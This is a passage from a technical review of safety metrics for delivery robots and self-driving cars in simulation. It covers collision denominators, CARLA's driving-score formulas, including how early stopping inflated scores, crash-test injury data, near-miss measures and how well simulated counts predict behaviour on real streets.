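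| Collisions per | Untrained model | Trained model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | 9.16 | 1.59 | 5.8 times |
| 100 m of progress along the route | 17.8 | 2.0 | 8.9 times |
| Completed delivery | 36.6 | 1.8 | 20 times |
| Minute spent deciding (estimate) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 times |

The first two rows are Xu and colleagues' figures, and the other two are calculated from their results. The per-episode figure understates the improvement because the untrained robot progressed only about 51 metres per trip, compared with about 80 for the trained one. The third row divides all collisions, including those on failed trips, by the number of successful trips, which made up 25% of the untrained robot's trips and 87.5% of the trained one's.

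The last row is an estimate based on the robots' average progress per decision, which was 0.62 m before training and 2.94 m after. This implies about 83 decisions per trip before training and 27 after. The rate of passive collisions was about 0.9 per minute of deciding in both cases. Training therefore seems to have reduced passive collisions mainly by getting the robot to its goal in fewer decisions, rather than by teaching it to stop in safer places.

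The choice of denominator matters much less when robots travel similar distances. The model that only copied the expert's choices had a version that didn't get stuck at the kerb. That version matched the best model's success rate and covered about the same distance, so the gap in collision rates was similar by either measure. Its rate was 3.3 times the best model's per episode and 3.4 times per 100 m.

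Distance is usually the best denominator for comparing robots that fail at different points, but the rate depends on which distance is used. RT-SAFE uses the farthest point the robot reached along its route, so a robot that wanders in circles adds collisions without adding to the denominator. SimWorld-Robotics reports how much closer the robot got to its goal, not how far it walked, so its collision counts can't be converted into a rate per kilometre walked.

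Dividing by distance also doesn't account for crowding. Across the eight models in RT-SAFE's main test, collisions rose by two-thirds from the easy setting to the hard one, from 24.4 to 40.7 per trip on the same routes. The number of moving actors also rose by two-thirds, from 60% to 100% of the full number, so the collision rate per actor was the same in both settings. The medium setting's rate per actor was about 13% lower, so the match may be partly luck, but a rate per 100 m clearly means little unless the crowd's density is given too.

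SidewalkBench returns the robot to its route after each failure to keep the distance comparable. Liu and colleagues count collisions, departures from the sidewalk and freezing per 100 m on the benchmark's long routes. OpenPilot, the best of the nine models they tested, had 0.68 failures per 100 m in the computer-generated scenes. At its average speed of 1.19 m/s, that is about one failure every two minutes. Liu and colleagues calculate that a typical 2 km food delivery would need 13.6 human takeovers at that rate.

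### Rates for signal violations

The number of signal violations per kilometre depends partly on how many signals a route has. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four driving programs on four sets of CARLA routes. One of them, InterFuser, ran between 0.11 and 0.69 red lights per kilometre, depending on the set. Some of that variation may come from the spacing of the lights rather than the driving.

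Dividing by the number of signals the car meets removes this problem. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports the percentage of times a car crossed a traffic light on red. The figure was 47% for one model and 27% for a version trained on 100 hours of driving. *Conditional Vehicle Trajectories Prediction in CARLA Urban Environment* (2019) uses a similar rate and points out as a weakness that a car can't run a green light, and that its speed and starting position affect which lights are green when it arrives.

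A violation rate should be compared with the rate for a robot that ignores signals. If lights are red half the time, a car that ignores them will score about 50%, so a score of 47% is barely better. If a pedestrian signal shows WALK for 12 seconds in every 90, a robot that ignores it will enter against the signal about 87% of the time. It is better to divide violations by the number of signals that forbid crossing when the robot arrives than by all signals encountered, because a robot that ignores signals then scores 100% everywhere.

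### CARLA's driving score

The CARLA simulator has a public leaderboard that ranks driving programs by a single number. On each route, the driving score is

$$\text{driving score} = R \times P,$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes and $P$ is a penalty that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes.

The leaderboard has used two formulas for $P$. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed number $p_j$. Version 2.1, which CARLA introduced in March 2025, adds up weights $c_j$ instead. With $n_j$ infractions of type $j$,

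$$P_{\text{old}}=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}, \qquad P_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

| Infraction | Old multiplier | New weight | New score after one infraction on a finished route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |

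A single infraction lowers the score by about the same amount under both formulas, but the old formula penalizes multiple infractions more heavily. Suppose a car finishes its route after hitting one pedestrian and running two red lights. The old formula gives $100 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.70 = 24.5$, and the new one gives $100/(1 + 1.0 + 2 \times 0.40) = 35.7$. If the car instead finishes after hitting ten pedestrians, the old score is 0.1 and the new one is 9.1.

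The change can also reverse a ranking. If one car hits a pedestrian and another runs two red lights, the old formula scores them 50 and 49, while the new formula scores them 50 and 55.6. A pedestrian collision carries the same penalty as running 1.9 red lights under the old formula and 2.5 under the new one.

Other tests still multiply penalties. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the old coefficients, and *BLUE* (2026) describes a CARLA test that also multiplies penalties, on routes of 1 to 2 km. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, has two scoring protocols. One penalizes slow driving within the score, and the other reports it separately and allows more time. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the program Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first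 and 73.86 under the second. A driving score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the formula and protocol.

### Stopping early to score higher

Under the old formula, a car could raise its score by refusing to finish. Each further kilometre added a little to $R$, but a careless car was also likely to commit infractions that multiplied the whole score down. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping pays. If infractions are spread evenly and the penalty for driving the whole route would be $q$, then a car that stops after a fraction $x$ of the route can expect about

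$$\text{old score}(x) = 100\,x\,q^{x}, \qquad x_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{\ln(1/q)} .$$

A robot scores highest by stopping before the finish whenever $q$ is below $1/e$, or about 0.37. Running three red lights is enough to bring $q$ below that threshold, since $0.7^3 = 0.343$.

Take a car that would run six red lights over the full route. Treating infractions as continuous, its scores are:

| Share of route completed | Old score | New score |
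|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.6 | 15.6 |
| 47% | 17.2 | 22.1 |
| 75% | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| 100% | 11.8 | 29.4 |

The old score peaks at about 47% of the route, while the new score, $100x/(1+2.4x)$, keeps rising to the end.

The effect was much larger on the leaderboard's long routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that their program, TF++, should stop after 1.18 km of a route of about 10 km. When it did not stop early, it completed an average of 68.53% of each validation route and scored 0.96. When they made it stop after about 1.5 km, it completed 11.47% and scored 5.10, about five times as high, although it drove no better.

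*CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that used this trick and won the sensor track of CARLA's 2024 challenge, scoring 6.87 while completing 18.08% of the routes. The team tried several stopping distances on the official test, from 1,300 m (a score of 3.93) to 2,400 m (6.35), and did best at 2,100 m. The difference between 2,100 m and 2,400 m may be noise, because three submissions at each distance averaged 5.87 and 5.8. The car stopped only when its steering was nearly straight, because other vehicles might have hit it if it had stopped in the middle of an intersection.

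A short trip can also improve a car's penalty factor even when the car isn't designed to stop early. In Zimmerlin and colleagues' validation runs, the program UniAD completed only 1.42% of the route and had an average penalty factor of 0.49. PDM-Lite, a program that reads the simulator's internal data, completed 92.35% and had a factor of 0.44. UniAD would look slightly safer if judged by infractions alone.

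CARLA changed the formula because competitors had begun looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. The new formula removes the incentive to stop early when infractions are spread evenly along the route, but not when the danger is near the end. A car with no infractions after 90% of the route has 90 points. If it has more than a 20% chance of hitting a pedestrian in the last tenth, it can expect a lower score by continuing, though at that level of risk stopping would also be the right decision on a real street.

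The new score still depends on route length. A car that runs one red light per kilometre scores 71.4 on a 1 km route and 20 on a 10 km route. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed multiplying route completion by the penalty per kilometre instead, which would give the car 70 on both routes. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalized score for long routes, where the ordinary score can fall as a car drives farther, even if its infraction rate stays the same.

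### How the weights decide the ranking

A single score needs a weight for each kind of event. The results that Zhuang and colleagues report show how much the choice can matter. GPT-4o had 12.29 collisions and 3.02 signal violations per trip, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 7.50 and 7.875. If every collision has a weight of 1 and a signal violation has a weight of $w$, the two models tie when

$$12.29 + 3.02\,w = 7.50 + 7.875\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \approx 0.99 .$$

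With QwenVL 72B included, four different rankings are possible.

| Weight of a signal violation | Safest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.99 | Gemini | GPT-4o | QwenVL |
| 0.99 to 1.84 | GPT-4o | Gemini | QwenVL |
| 1.84 to about 28 | GPT-4o | QwenVL | Gemini |
| Above about 28 | QwenVL | GPT-4o | Gemini |

CARLA's new weights would put Gemini ahead of GPT-4o, whatever the mix of pedestrians and vehicles in their dynamic collisions. But the counting rule also affects the ranking, like an unstated weight. If counting each crossing once, instead of each action, brought Gemini's figure below GPT-4o's, Gemini would rank as safer at any weight.

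Weights don't always matter this much. Xu and colleagues combine RT-SAFE's events into a penalty of $C + H + 10V$, where $C$, $H$ and $V$ are the numbers of collisions, hazard contacts and traffic violations. They say they chose the weight of 10 without calibrating it against physical harm, and they don't report results for other weights. In the hard real-time runs, any weight from 0 to about 30 gives the same ranking of the eight models, because the robots had more than 200 collisions for every violation. The penalty is in effect a collision count, and it has the same problems with repeated contacts.

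Leaving an event out of a score gives it a weight of zero. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a driving program's violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03% when its developers added a training objective for obeying red lights. But all six of the program's overall scores on nuPlan tests also fell, because nuPlan's score doesn't include red lights. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would have rejected the version with fewer violations.

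### Where weights could come from

Developers often choose penalties by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers rewards used to train self-driving cars, finds both manually set collision penalties and penalties that grow with the damage or the car's speed at impact. Penalties tied to damage or speed are easier to defend because they can reflect how badly a collision is likely to injure someone.

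Another approach is to work out the trade-offs that a set of weights implies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares leaving the car parked with a gamble between a successful trip and a crash. A scoring rule's indifference point is the crash probability at which it rates the two options equally. This probability can be converted into kilometres per collision and compared with the risk that people actually accept.

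CARLA's driving score does badly on this test. A parked car scores 0, while a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, so driving scores higher than staying parked even if a collision is certain. The score is reasonable for ranking programs, but a high score can't support a claim that a car is safe enough to drive.

The rewards in RT-SAFE's training experiment look lenient too. The robot gained 1 point per metre of progress and lost 10 for each active collision, so on those two terms alone it would break even if it hit something every 10 metres. These weights matter most when safety and progress conflict. The trained robot did much better than one collision every 10 metres, probably because it could usually avoid people without losing much progress.

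The weight for a signal violation could be the chance that it leads to a crash, multiplied by the weight of that crash. This makes sense if the simulator has no realistic cross traffic. When cross traffic is realistic, some violations already lead to recorded collisions, so weighting violations for crash risk counts the same danger twice. The violations would still be worth reporting if the law requires robots to obey signals.

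### One score, separate counts or safe success rate

The safe success rate needs no weights. *SAM* (2019) used an early version for simulated cars, called Traffic-school, which counted a route as a success only if the car arrived on time without crashing, running a red light, or entering the opposite lane or the sidewalk. Bench2Drive's success rate is similar. TF++ had a driving score of 84.21 on Bench2Drive but a success rate of 67.27%, meaning that it left about a third of the routes unfinished or committed an infraction on them.

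A safe success rate depends strongly on the length of the trip. If failures occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per 100 m, the chance of travelling $d$ hundred metres without a failure is $e^{-\lambda d}$. At OpenPilot's rate of 0.68, the chance is 51% for a 100-metre trip and about one in 800,000 for a 2 km delivery.

On a hard test, the rate can also be too low to distinguish the robots. In RT-SAFE's real-time runs at default settings, only six of 864 trips were safe successes, four by Claude Sonnet 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other six models scored zero, although their average collisions per trip ranged from 20.9 to 59.5.

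Another weakness is that any event makes a trip count as a failure, however serious the event is, as *PlanT 2.0* notes of Bench2Drive's success rate. For example, imaginary robots A and B always reach their goal. Robot A hits a pedestrian on every second trip but never breaks a signal, while robot B runs one red light on every trip but never hits anything. Robot A would have a success rate of 50% and robot B a rate of 0%.

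| Measure | Hits a pedestrian every second trip | Runs one red light every trip |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1 driving score | 75 | 71.4 |
| Safe success rate | 50% | 0% |
| Pedestrian collisions per trip | 0.5 | 0 |
| Signal violations per trip | 0 | 1 |

The robot that hits people scores better on both summaries. The separate counts make the difference obvious, though they don't measure how dangerous the red-light crossings are.

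Separate counts can rank two robots without weights only when one is at least as good as the other on every count. Otherwise, someone has to judge which counts matter more. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) sensibly reports route completion and the infraction penalty alongside CARLA's score, which shows whether a low score comes from poor progress or from violations. Sidewalk tests should go further and publish each count with the distance travelled and the number of signals faced. If they also publish a combined score, they should state the range of weights over which the ranking holds. For GPT-4o and Gemini, that would have shown that the order depends on whether a signal violation is weighted slightly more or slightly less than a collision.

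## How hard a collision was, and how close the misses were

Nudging an adult's shin and knocking a toddler over each add one to a robot's count of pedestrian collisions. The harm depends on the closing speed, the masses, the body part struck, the person's age, and whether the person falls. Most of the simulated tests described so far don't score any of these. CARLA's weights, for example, depend on what the car hit but not on how fast it was going.

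### Why energy alone doesn't give injury

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a robot that doubles its speed carries four times the energy.

| Moving object | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg robot | 1 m/s | 25 J |
| 50 kg robot | 2 m/s | 100 J |
| 1,500 kg car | 2 m/s | 3,000 J |
| 1,500 kg car | 50 km/h | about 145,000 J |

At 2 m/s the car has 30 times the robot's energy, but a pedestrian doesn't absorb all of it, because the car keeps most of its speed. The energy available to deform the two bodies in a direct hit is

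$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v^2,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $v$ is the closing speed. For an 80 kg adult standing still, this gives about 62 J for the robot at 2 m/s and 152 J for the car. The car's figure is only 2.5 times as high, though a car can also run over the person afterwards, which the formula leaves out.

Two collisions with the same $E$ can cause very different injuries. A soft bumper spreads the blow over a longer time than a hard shell does, which lowers the peak force. A blow that bruises a thigh might fracture a skull. If the person falls, they hit the ground in a second impact whose severity depends little on $E$.

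### Crash tests with dummies

The best direct evidence comes from Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. At a Swiss car-crash facility, they drove a wheeled mobility device called Qolo along a rail into two dummies, one representing a 15 kg child aged three to five and the other an 81.5 kg man. Qolo weighed 60 kg empty, about as much as a delivery robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. A flat nylon plate on its front struck the dummies at 1.0, 1.5 or about 3.1 m/s. The highest speed is roughly the closing speed when a robot moving at 1.5 m/s meets someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

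The table gives the estimated risk of a serious injury to the child, and of a broken shinbone for the adult.

| Body part struck | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg | Very low | Very low | 14% |
| Child's neck, 133 kg | No sign of injury | No sign of injury | 20% |
| Child's chest, 60 kg | Not significant | Not significant | 32.4% |
| Child's chest, 133 kg | Not significant | Not significant | 50.8% |
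| Adult's shin, 133 kg | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

For comparison, car-safety ratings accept a 5% chance of serious injury and treat 20% as the limit.

The head result comes from the head injury criterion (HIC), which engineers calculate from the head's acceleration $a(t)$, in multiples of gravity:

$$\text{HIC}_{15}=\max_{t_2-t_1\,\le\,15\text{ ms}}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}.$$

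The head injury criterion (HIC) rises steeply with acceleration because of its exponent of 2.5. When the impact speed increased from 1.5 to 3.1 m/s, the impact energy rose about fourfold, but the HIC rose twelvefold, from 44 to 549.

Extra mass had a smaller effect. In the chest tests at 3.1 m/s, the heavier device had 2.2 times the kinetic energy of the lighter one, yet the peak force was almost identical (1.27 against 1.26 kilonewtons). This is partly because the child weighs so little that the extra mass raises $E$ by only 12%. The heavier device still compressed the chest further (27.6 mm against 23.4 mm), which accounts for the higher injury risk. For blows to a child's head, Paez-Granados and Billard calculated that the robot's mass hardly matters above 20 kg.

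Falls were dangerous at every speed. In 7 of the 14 child tests, and in one of the three in which the adult fell, the head hit the concrete hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. These tests measure how bad a fall is but not how often a collision causes one, because a dummy can't step to recover its balance. Some people can't either, and Paez-Granados and Billard point out that older pedestrians fall more easily and take longer to recover.

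The percentages are rough because there were only 19 impacts, and the child's risks are scaled from adult injury data because data on children are scarce. The adult dummy represents an average man, but the fracture risk for women over 70 is 1.89 times the reference level, based on bone-strength data.

Paez-Granados and Billard recommend a closing speed below 1.5 m/s or an absorbent cover. The speed limit is hard to meet because the robot has to come almost to a stop if someone is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. A rubber cover may therefore be more practical. In their computer model, rubber cut the HIC by up to 93% compared with harder plastic, though they had checked the model against crash tests with only one material.

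The international safety standard for service robots, ISO 13482, is of limited use for sidewalk deliveries. Its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 and will replace the 2014 edition. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment has clauses on collisions and on robots that become unstable during a collision. It defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk. This can be a relative speed, which fits the crash-test results. But the draft sets no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people, and it leaves self-driving cargo transporters to a separate standard. A delivery robot that crosses streets could therefore need other rules for much of its trip.

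### Scores that include impact speed

Simulated driving tests have gone further than sidewalk tests in scoring severity. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, put driving programs into emergencies built from real camera recordings. Another vehicle stands in the car's lane, drifts into it head-on, or crosses from the side, and the car will hit it in about four seconds unless it brakes or steers. The score for each run is

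$$\text{NNS}=\begin{cases}5 & \text{no collision}\\ 4\,\max(0,\;1-v_i/v_r) & \text{collision,}\end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ is the relative speed at impact and $v_r$ is what it would have been if the car had done nothing. A car that brakes from a 15 m/s impact to a 5 m/s one scores 2.67.

Scoring how hard a collision was rewards a program for braking even when it can't avoid the crash. In the side scenarios, a simple program that only braked for objects ahead crashed in every run and scored 1.43. UniAD, a learned driving program, crashed less often, in 79.6% of runs, but scored lower, 1.26, because it hit harder.

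The newest results show the same effect. *AutoVLA-D* (2026) presents a driving program of that name and compares it with earlier programs on the benchmark. The last column below is estimated from the scores and collision rates in the head-on scenarios.

| Program | Collision rate | Score | Average impact speed, as a share of $v_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA-D | 44% | 3.43 | 64% |
| ImagiDrive-S | 74% | 2.45 | 61% |
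| Impromptu VLA | 59% | 2.31 | 89% |

ImagiDrive-S crashed more often than Impromptu VLA but scored higher, apparently because it had usually slowed much more before impact. Whether that makes it safer depends on how fast the cars were going. The score depends on impact speed relative to $v_r$, so slowing from 20 to 10 m/s earns the same 2 points as slowing from 2 to 1 m/s, although a crash at 10 m/s could kill someone and one at 1 m/s would barely dent a bumper. The NeuroNCAP score therefore measures how well a program reacts, and only indirectly how badly it would hurt anyone. It also excludes pedestrians, because Ljungbergh and colleagues' image generator can't handle bodies that change shape.

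Reporting the impact speed avoids the problem with $v_r$. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) does this for three driving programs on simulated routes. VLM-RL had the fewest collisions, 0.13 per episode, at an average impact speed of 4.59 km/h. The paper's own program had 0.20 per episode, at an average of 0.69 km/h. At equal mass, an impact at 4.59 km/h has about 44 times the energy of one at 0.69 km/h, so almost any severity measure would rank the paper's program as better than VLM-RL.

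Another measure is delta-v, the change in velocity that a collision causes. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes it as the best severity measure available without crash-test equipment, and uses published curves that convert it into injury risk for people inside vehicles. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) calculates it for at-fault collisions in simulated traffic. For a robot of mass $m_r$ that hits a standing person of mass $m_p$ squarely, the person's delta-v is

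$$\Delta v_p=(1+e)\,\frac{m_r}{m_r+m_p}\,v,$$

where $e$ describes how much the two bounce apart. With the paper's value for vehicles, $e=0.1$, a 50 kg robot at 2 m/s changes an 80 kg adult's velocity by 0.85 m/s and a 15 kg child's by 1.7 m/s. The paper itself computes delta-v for the vehicle under test. A sidewalk test would need to compute it for the pedestrian, and the injury curves for car occupants wouldn't apply.

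Few scores depend on both the impact speed and the type of road user hit. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses both to grade a car's failure to detect something it might hit, with values from 0.9 for almost no effect down to 0 for a high probability of death.

### RT-SAFE's six-second penalty

RT-SAFE's 6-second recovery delay after an active collision represents the time the robot loses, whatever happened to the person, so it doesn't measure the severity of the collision. Xu and colleagues took the idea from research on how robots get up after a fall, and they describe the 6 seconds as a benchmark parameter.

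The robot loses 6 seconds for hitting a person, whether it brushes a sleeve or strikes a child's head. It also loses 6 seconds for stumbling over a trip hazard, and 9 for hitting a building, because the simulator takes another 3 to reposition it. A passive collision adds no recovery time. Only the rule that a vehicle collision ends the trip reflects severity, and that rule depends on the type of object, not its speed.

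Whether a collision was passive or active partly indicates how severe it was. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s into a standing robot hits it at 1.4 m/s, just under the limit that Paez-Granados and Billard recommend. If the robot is moving towards the pedestrian at its normal 2 m/s, the closing speed is 3.4 m/s, faster than any of the crash tests, and the impact energy is about six times as high. Most collisions in the real-time runs were passive, so they were probably at the mild end. Someone could still trip over a standing robot, and the dummies' falls were no safer at low speed.

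The simulator already tracks how fast both parties are moving, so it could log the closing speed at each contact with little extra work. The closing speed, the contact height and the person's size would together be enough to distinguish a bumped shin from a blow to a child's chest.

### How to measure a near miss

Collisions are rare on real streets, so traffic researchers also measure encounters that came close. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two parties would touch if both kept their present speed and direction:

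$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}} .$$

If a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.4 m/s head straight for each other from 3.6 m apart, the time to collision (TTC) is 3.6/2.4 = 1.5 seconds. If the robot stops instantly, the TTC rises at once to 3.6/1.4 ≈ 2.6 seconds, although the gap hasn't changed.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a pedestrian steps off a paving stone at 10.0 seconds and the robot rolls onto it at 11.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. TTC is a forecast that changes from moment to moment, while PET is measured from what happened. If a robot brakes a few inches from someone and then waits, there is no PET to record, because the robot never reaches the spot where the person was. TTC misses close passes on parallel paths, because the robot and the person are not on course to collide.

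TTC is already one component of the score in the NAVSIM test, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), so a car can lose points without touching anything. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) counts an encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle as a conflict if the TTC drops below 2 seconds in any frame.

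### Near misses with delivery robots

In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) measured PET for real delivery robots. They filmed ten places on Northern Arizona University's campus, where Starship's robots travel at about 1.8 m/s, and reviewed 187 hours of video. After removing cases in which someone approached a robot on purpose, they had 192 encounters between a robot and a pedestrian or cyclist with a PET of 5 seconds or less.

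They classed 40 of these as dangerous, meaning a PET of at most 1.5 seconds, and 66 as moderate, up to 3 seconds. Thirty-eight of the dangerous conflicts involved pedestrians. Twelve had a PET of zero, meaning that the person and the robot touched or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot. Based on the average robot traffic at each site, the cameras probably recorded about 3,000 robot passes, so roughly one pass in 75 led to a dangerous conflict.

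Of the 169 pedestrians who met a robot, 113 swerved, stopped or changed speed to avoid it. When the robot reached the crossing point first, 29% of encounters were dangerous, compared with 14% when the pedestrian did. In a statistical model that also included direction of travel and swerving, the odds of a more severe encounter were almost six times as high when the robot was first. This suggests making robots less likely to cut in front of people.

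"Dangerous" may be too strong a word for many of these encounters. Gehrke and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat subjective and arbitrary" and took them partly from a study of cyclists and turning cars. A car at 30 km/h covers 12.5 metres in 1.5 seconds, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers only 2.1 metres, and people on a busy path often cross that closely behind one another. The researchers also kept the lower PET when two reviewers' timings differed by less than a second, and this could move an encounter from moderate to dangerous.

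Other field studies describe similar behaviour without timing it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports abrupt stops and near-collisions in a business district, where people looking down at their phones came upon robots at knee level. Marohn (2025) documents pedestrians swerving around a sidewalk robot.

### Whether near misses predict crashes

The main reason to use near misses is practical. Researchers can't analyse crashes if a robot has had none, but Gehrke and colleagues found enough close encounters in 187 hours of video to see where and how they happen. Crashes and near misses may also share causes. A robot that cuts in front of people leaves them less time to react, and eventually someone will react too late.

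There is much less direct evidence. Gehrke and colleagues cite several studies in support of PET, including one of 2,473 pedestrians and 2,897 turning vehicles in Beijing. They describe these studies as showing that PET identifies risky encounters and the conditions that produce them. That is weaker than showing that places with more short PETs later have more crashes. They also cite a warning, from a study of pedestrians and cyclists on another campus, that PET alone may not capture severity in shared spaces.

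The campus data can't settle the question because they contain no confirmed crash. Two cars with a PET of zero must have crashed, since they were in the same spot at the same moment. The twelve cases with a PET of zero here may not have been crashes, because a person can step over a knee-high robot.

The ratio of near misses to crashes may also differ between designs. A robot with excellent brakes might approach people closely but stop in time, recording many short TTCs and hardly any collisions. A slower robot with poor sensors might have fewer close encounters but hit someone in a larger share of them. Near misses are therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of the same robot, or two routes, than for ranking different robots. Delivery companies have made enough trips that they could test whether the robots and places with the most near misses also have the most crashes. Starship,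 for example, had made three million deliveries by February 2022.

### Harm without contact

Some harm does not appear in a collision log because nobody touches the robot. A pedestrian going around the robot may step off the kerb into the path of a car. A driver may brake hard for a robot in the road and be hit from behind. A robot may also block a wheelchair user's way. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* reports observations of robots stalled at sidewalk ramps, which may be the user's only way onto the pavement.

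Near-miss measures don't reliably catch these cases either. If a wheelchair user waits half a minute for a robot to clear a ramp, the PET is long or undefined, so the encounter looks safe. On a sidewalk 1.8 metres wide, a robot 0.6 metres wide that stops in the middle leaves 0.6 metres on each side, too narrow for most wheelchairs. Stopping at the edge would leave 1.2 metres on one side. The collision count is the same for both positions unless somebody bumps into the robot.

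RT-SAFE's robots stood still for about 19 minutes on each hard trip. On a real sidewalk, that would be a serious obstruction even without any contact. A simulator could record for how many seconds the robot leaves too little room for a wheelchair to pass, how many pedestrians leave the sidewalk near it, and how often vehicles brake hard because of it. VehicleArena's check on the surrounding traffic already does something similar for cars. The pedestrian count works only if simulated people can change course. If they follow fixed paths, they will never step into the road to get past a robot, and the count will be zero however badly the robot blocks the way.

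## Whether simulated counts predict behaviour on real streets

Suppose a delivery robot has 0.3 collisions per 100 metres in a simulated city. Concluding that it would have about 0.3 per 100 metres on a real sidewalk requires four assumptions:

- The simulated people and vehicles behave like real ones.
- The robot sees and moves in the simulator as it would on the street.
- The scenarios cover what the robot will meet, in roughly the right proportions.
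- Neither the developers nor the training process has fitted the robot to the score.

Predicting which of two robots will collide more often requires a less accurate simulation than predicting how often each will collide. An error that doubles both robots' counts makes both rates wrong but leaves their order unchanged.

### Pedestrians who cooperate and pedestrians who don't

Liu and colleagues, at UCLA and the delivery company Coco Robotics, used SidewalkBench to test nine models that steer a robot from camera images. Five of the models were trained on general navigation data. The other four (MIMIC, S2E, FlowPilot and OpenPilot) were trained on 50 to 1,000 hours of sidewalk trips by robots that people steered remotely.

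The benchmark has 330 short tests without pedestrians, on straight sidewalks, curves and crosswalks. It also has 105 long routes totalling 36.5 km, and 800 tests with pedestrians, 100 for each of eight behaviours. The pedestrians in these 800 tests follow scripts that force the robot to react. For example, someone crossing from the side walks at whatever speed will cause a collision if the robot keeps going.

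The last four columns of the table give the percentage of tests in which the robot hit a pedestrian, by where the pedestrian came from. The second column covers failures on the long computer-generated routes, meaning collisions, departures from the sidewalk and freezing.

| Model | Failures per 100 m | Success on an empty straight sidewalk (%) | Head-on | From the side | From behind | On a crosswalk |
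|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 25.24 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| InternVLA-N1 | 12.92 | 20.0 | 8.4 | 29.6 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| CityWalker | 11.10 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 22.2 | 0.2 | 37.6 |
| NoMaD | 8.70 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 42.6 |
| MBRA | 7.10 | 32.4 | 26.4 | 68.6 | 36.6 | 60.4 |
| S2E | 2.36 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 1.4 | 83.4 |
| MIMIC | 1.41 | 60.2 | 96.6 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| FlowPilot | 1.34 | 66.8 | 55.4 | 78.2 | 8.8 | 76.8 |
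| OpenPilot | 0.68 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 99.8 |

OpenPilot was the best model on the long routes, but it hit the pedestrian in 82.6% of the head-on tests and nearly all of the crosswalk tests. One reason is that the pedestrians on the long routes behave differently. They use optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a method in which each party changes its velocity just enough to avoid a collision, assuming the other does half the avoiding. Because these pedestrians step aside, a robot that rarely yields can still do well on the long routes.

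The weaker models had low collision rates partly because they encountered fewer people. ViNT hit almost nobody, but it completed only 15.4% of the route on average on an empty straight sidewalk. InternVLA-N1, which includes a language model, hit few people and kept a minimum distance of 1.35 m in its successful head-on tests, so Liu and colleagues suggest it may be good at reasoning about people. But NoMaD, a far smaller model with no language component, hit people just as rarely in head-on tests and kept 1.44 m away. InternVLA-N1 and NoMaD both failed most of the tests without pedestrians.

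In the campus videos from Arizona, two-thirds of the people who met a delivery robot changed course or speed to avoid it, and a third didn't. A test with only ORCA pedestrians, which avoid the robot, will therefore probably make it look safer than it is, while a test with only scripted pedestrians, which don't, will make it look more dangerous.

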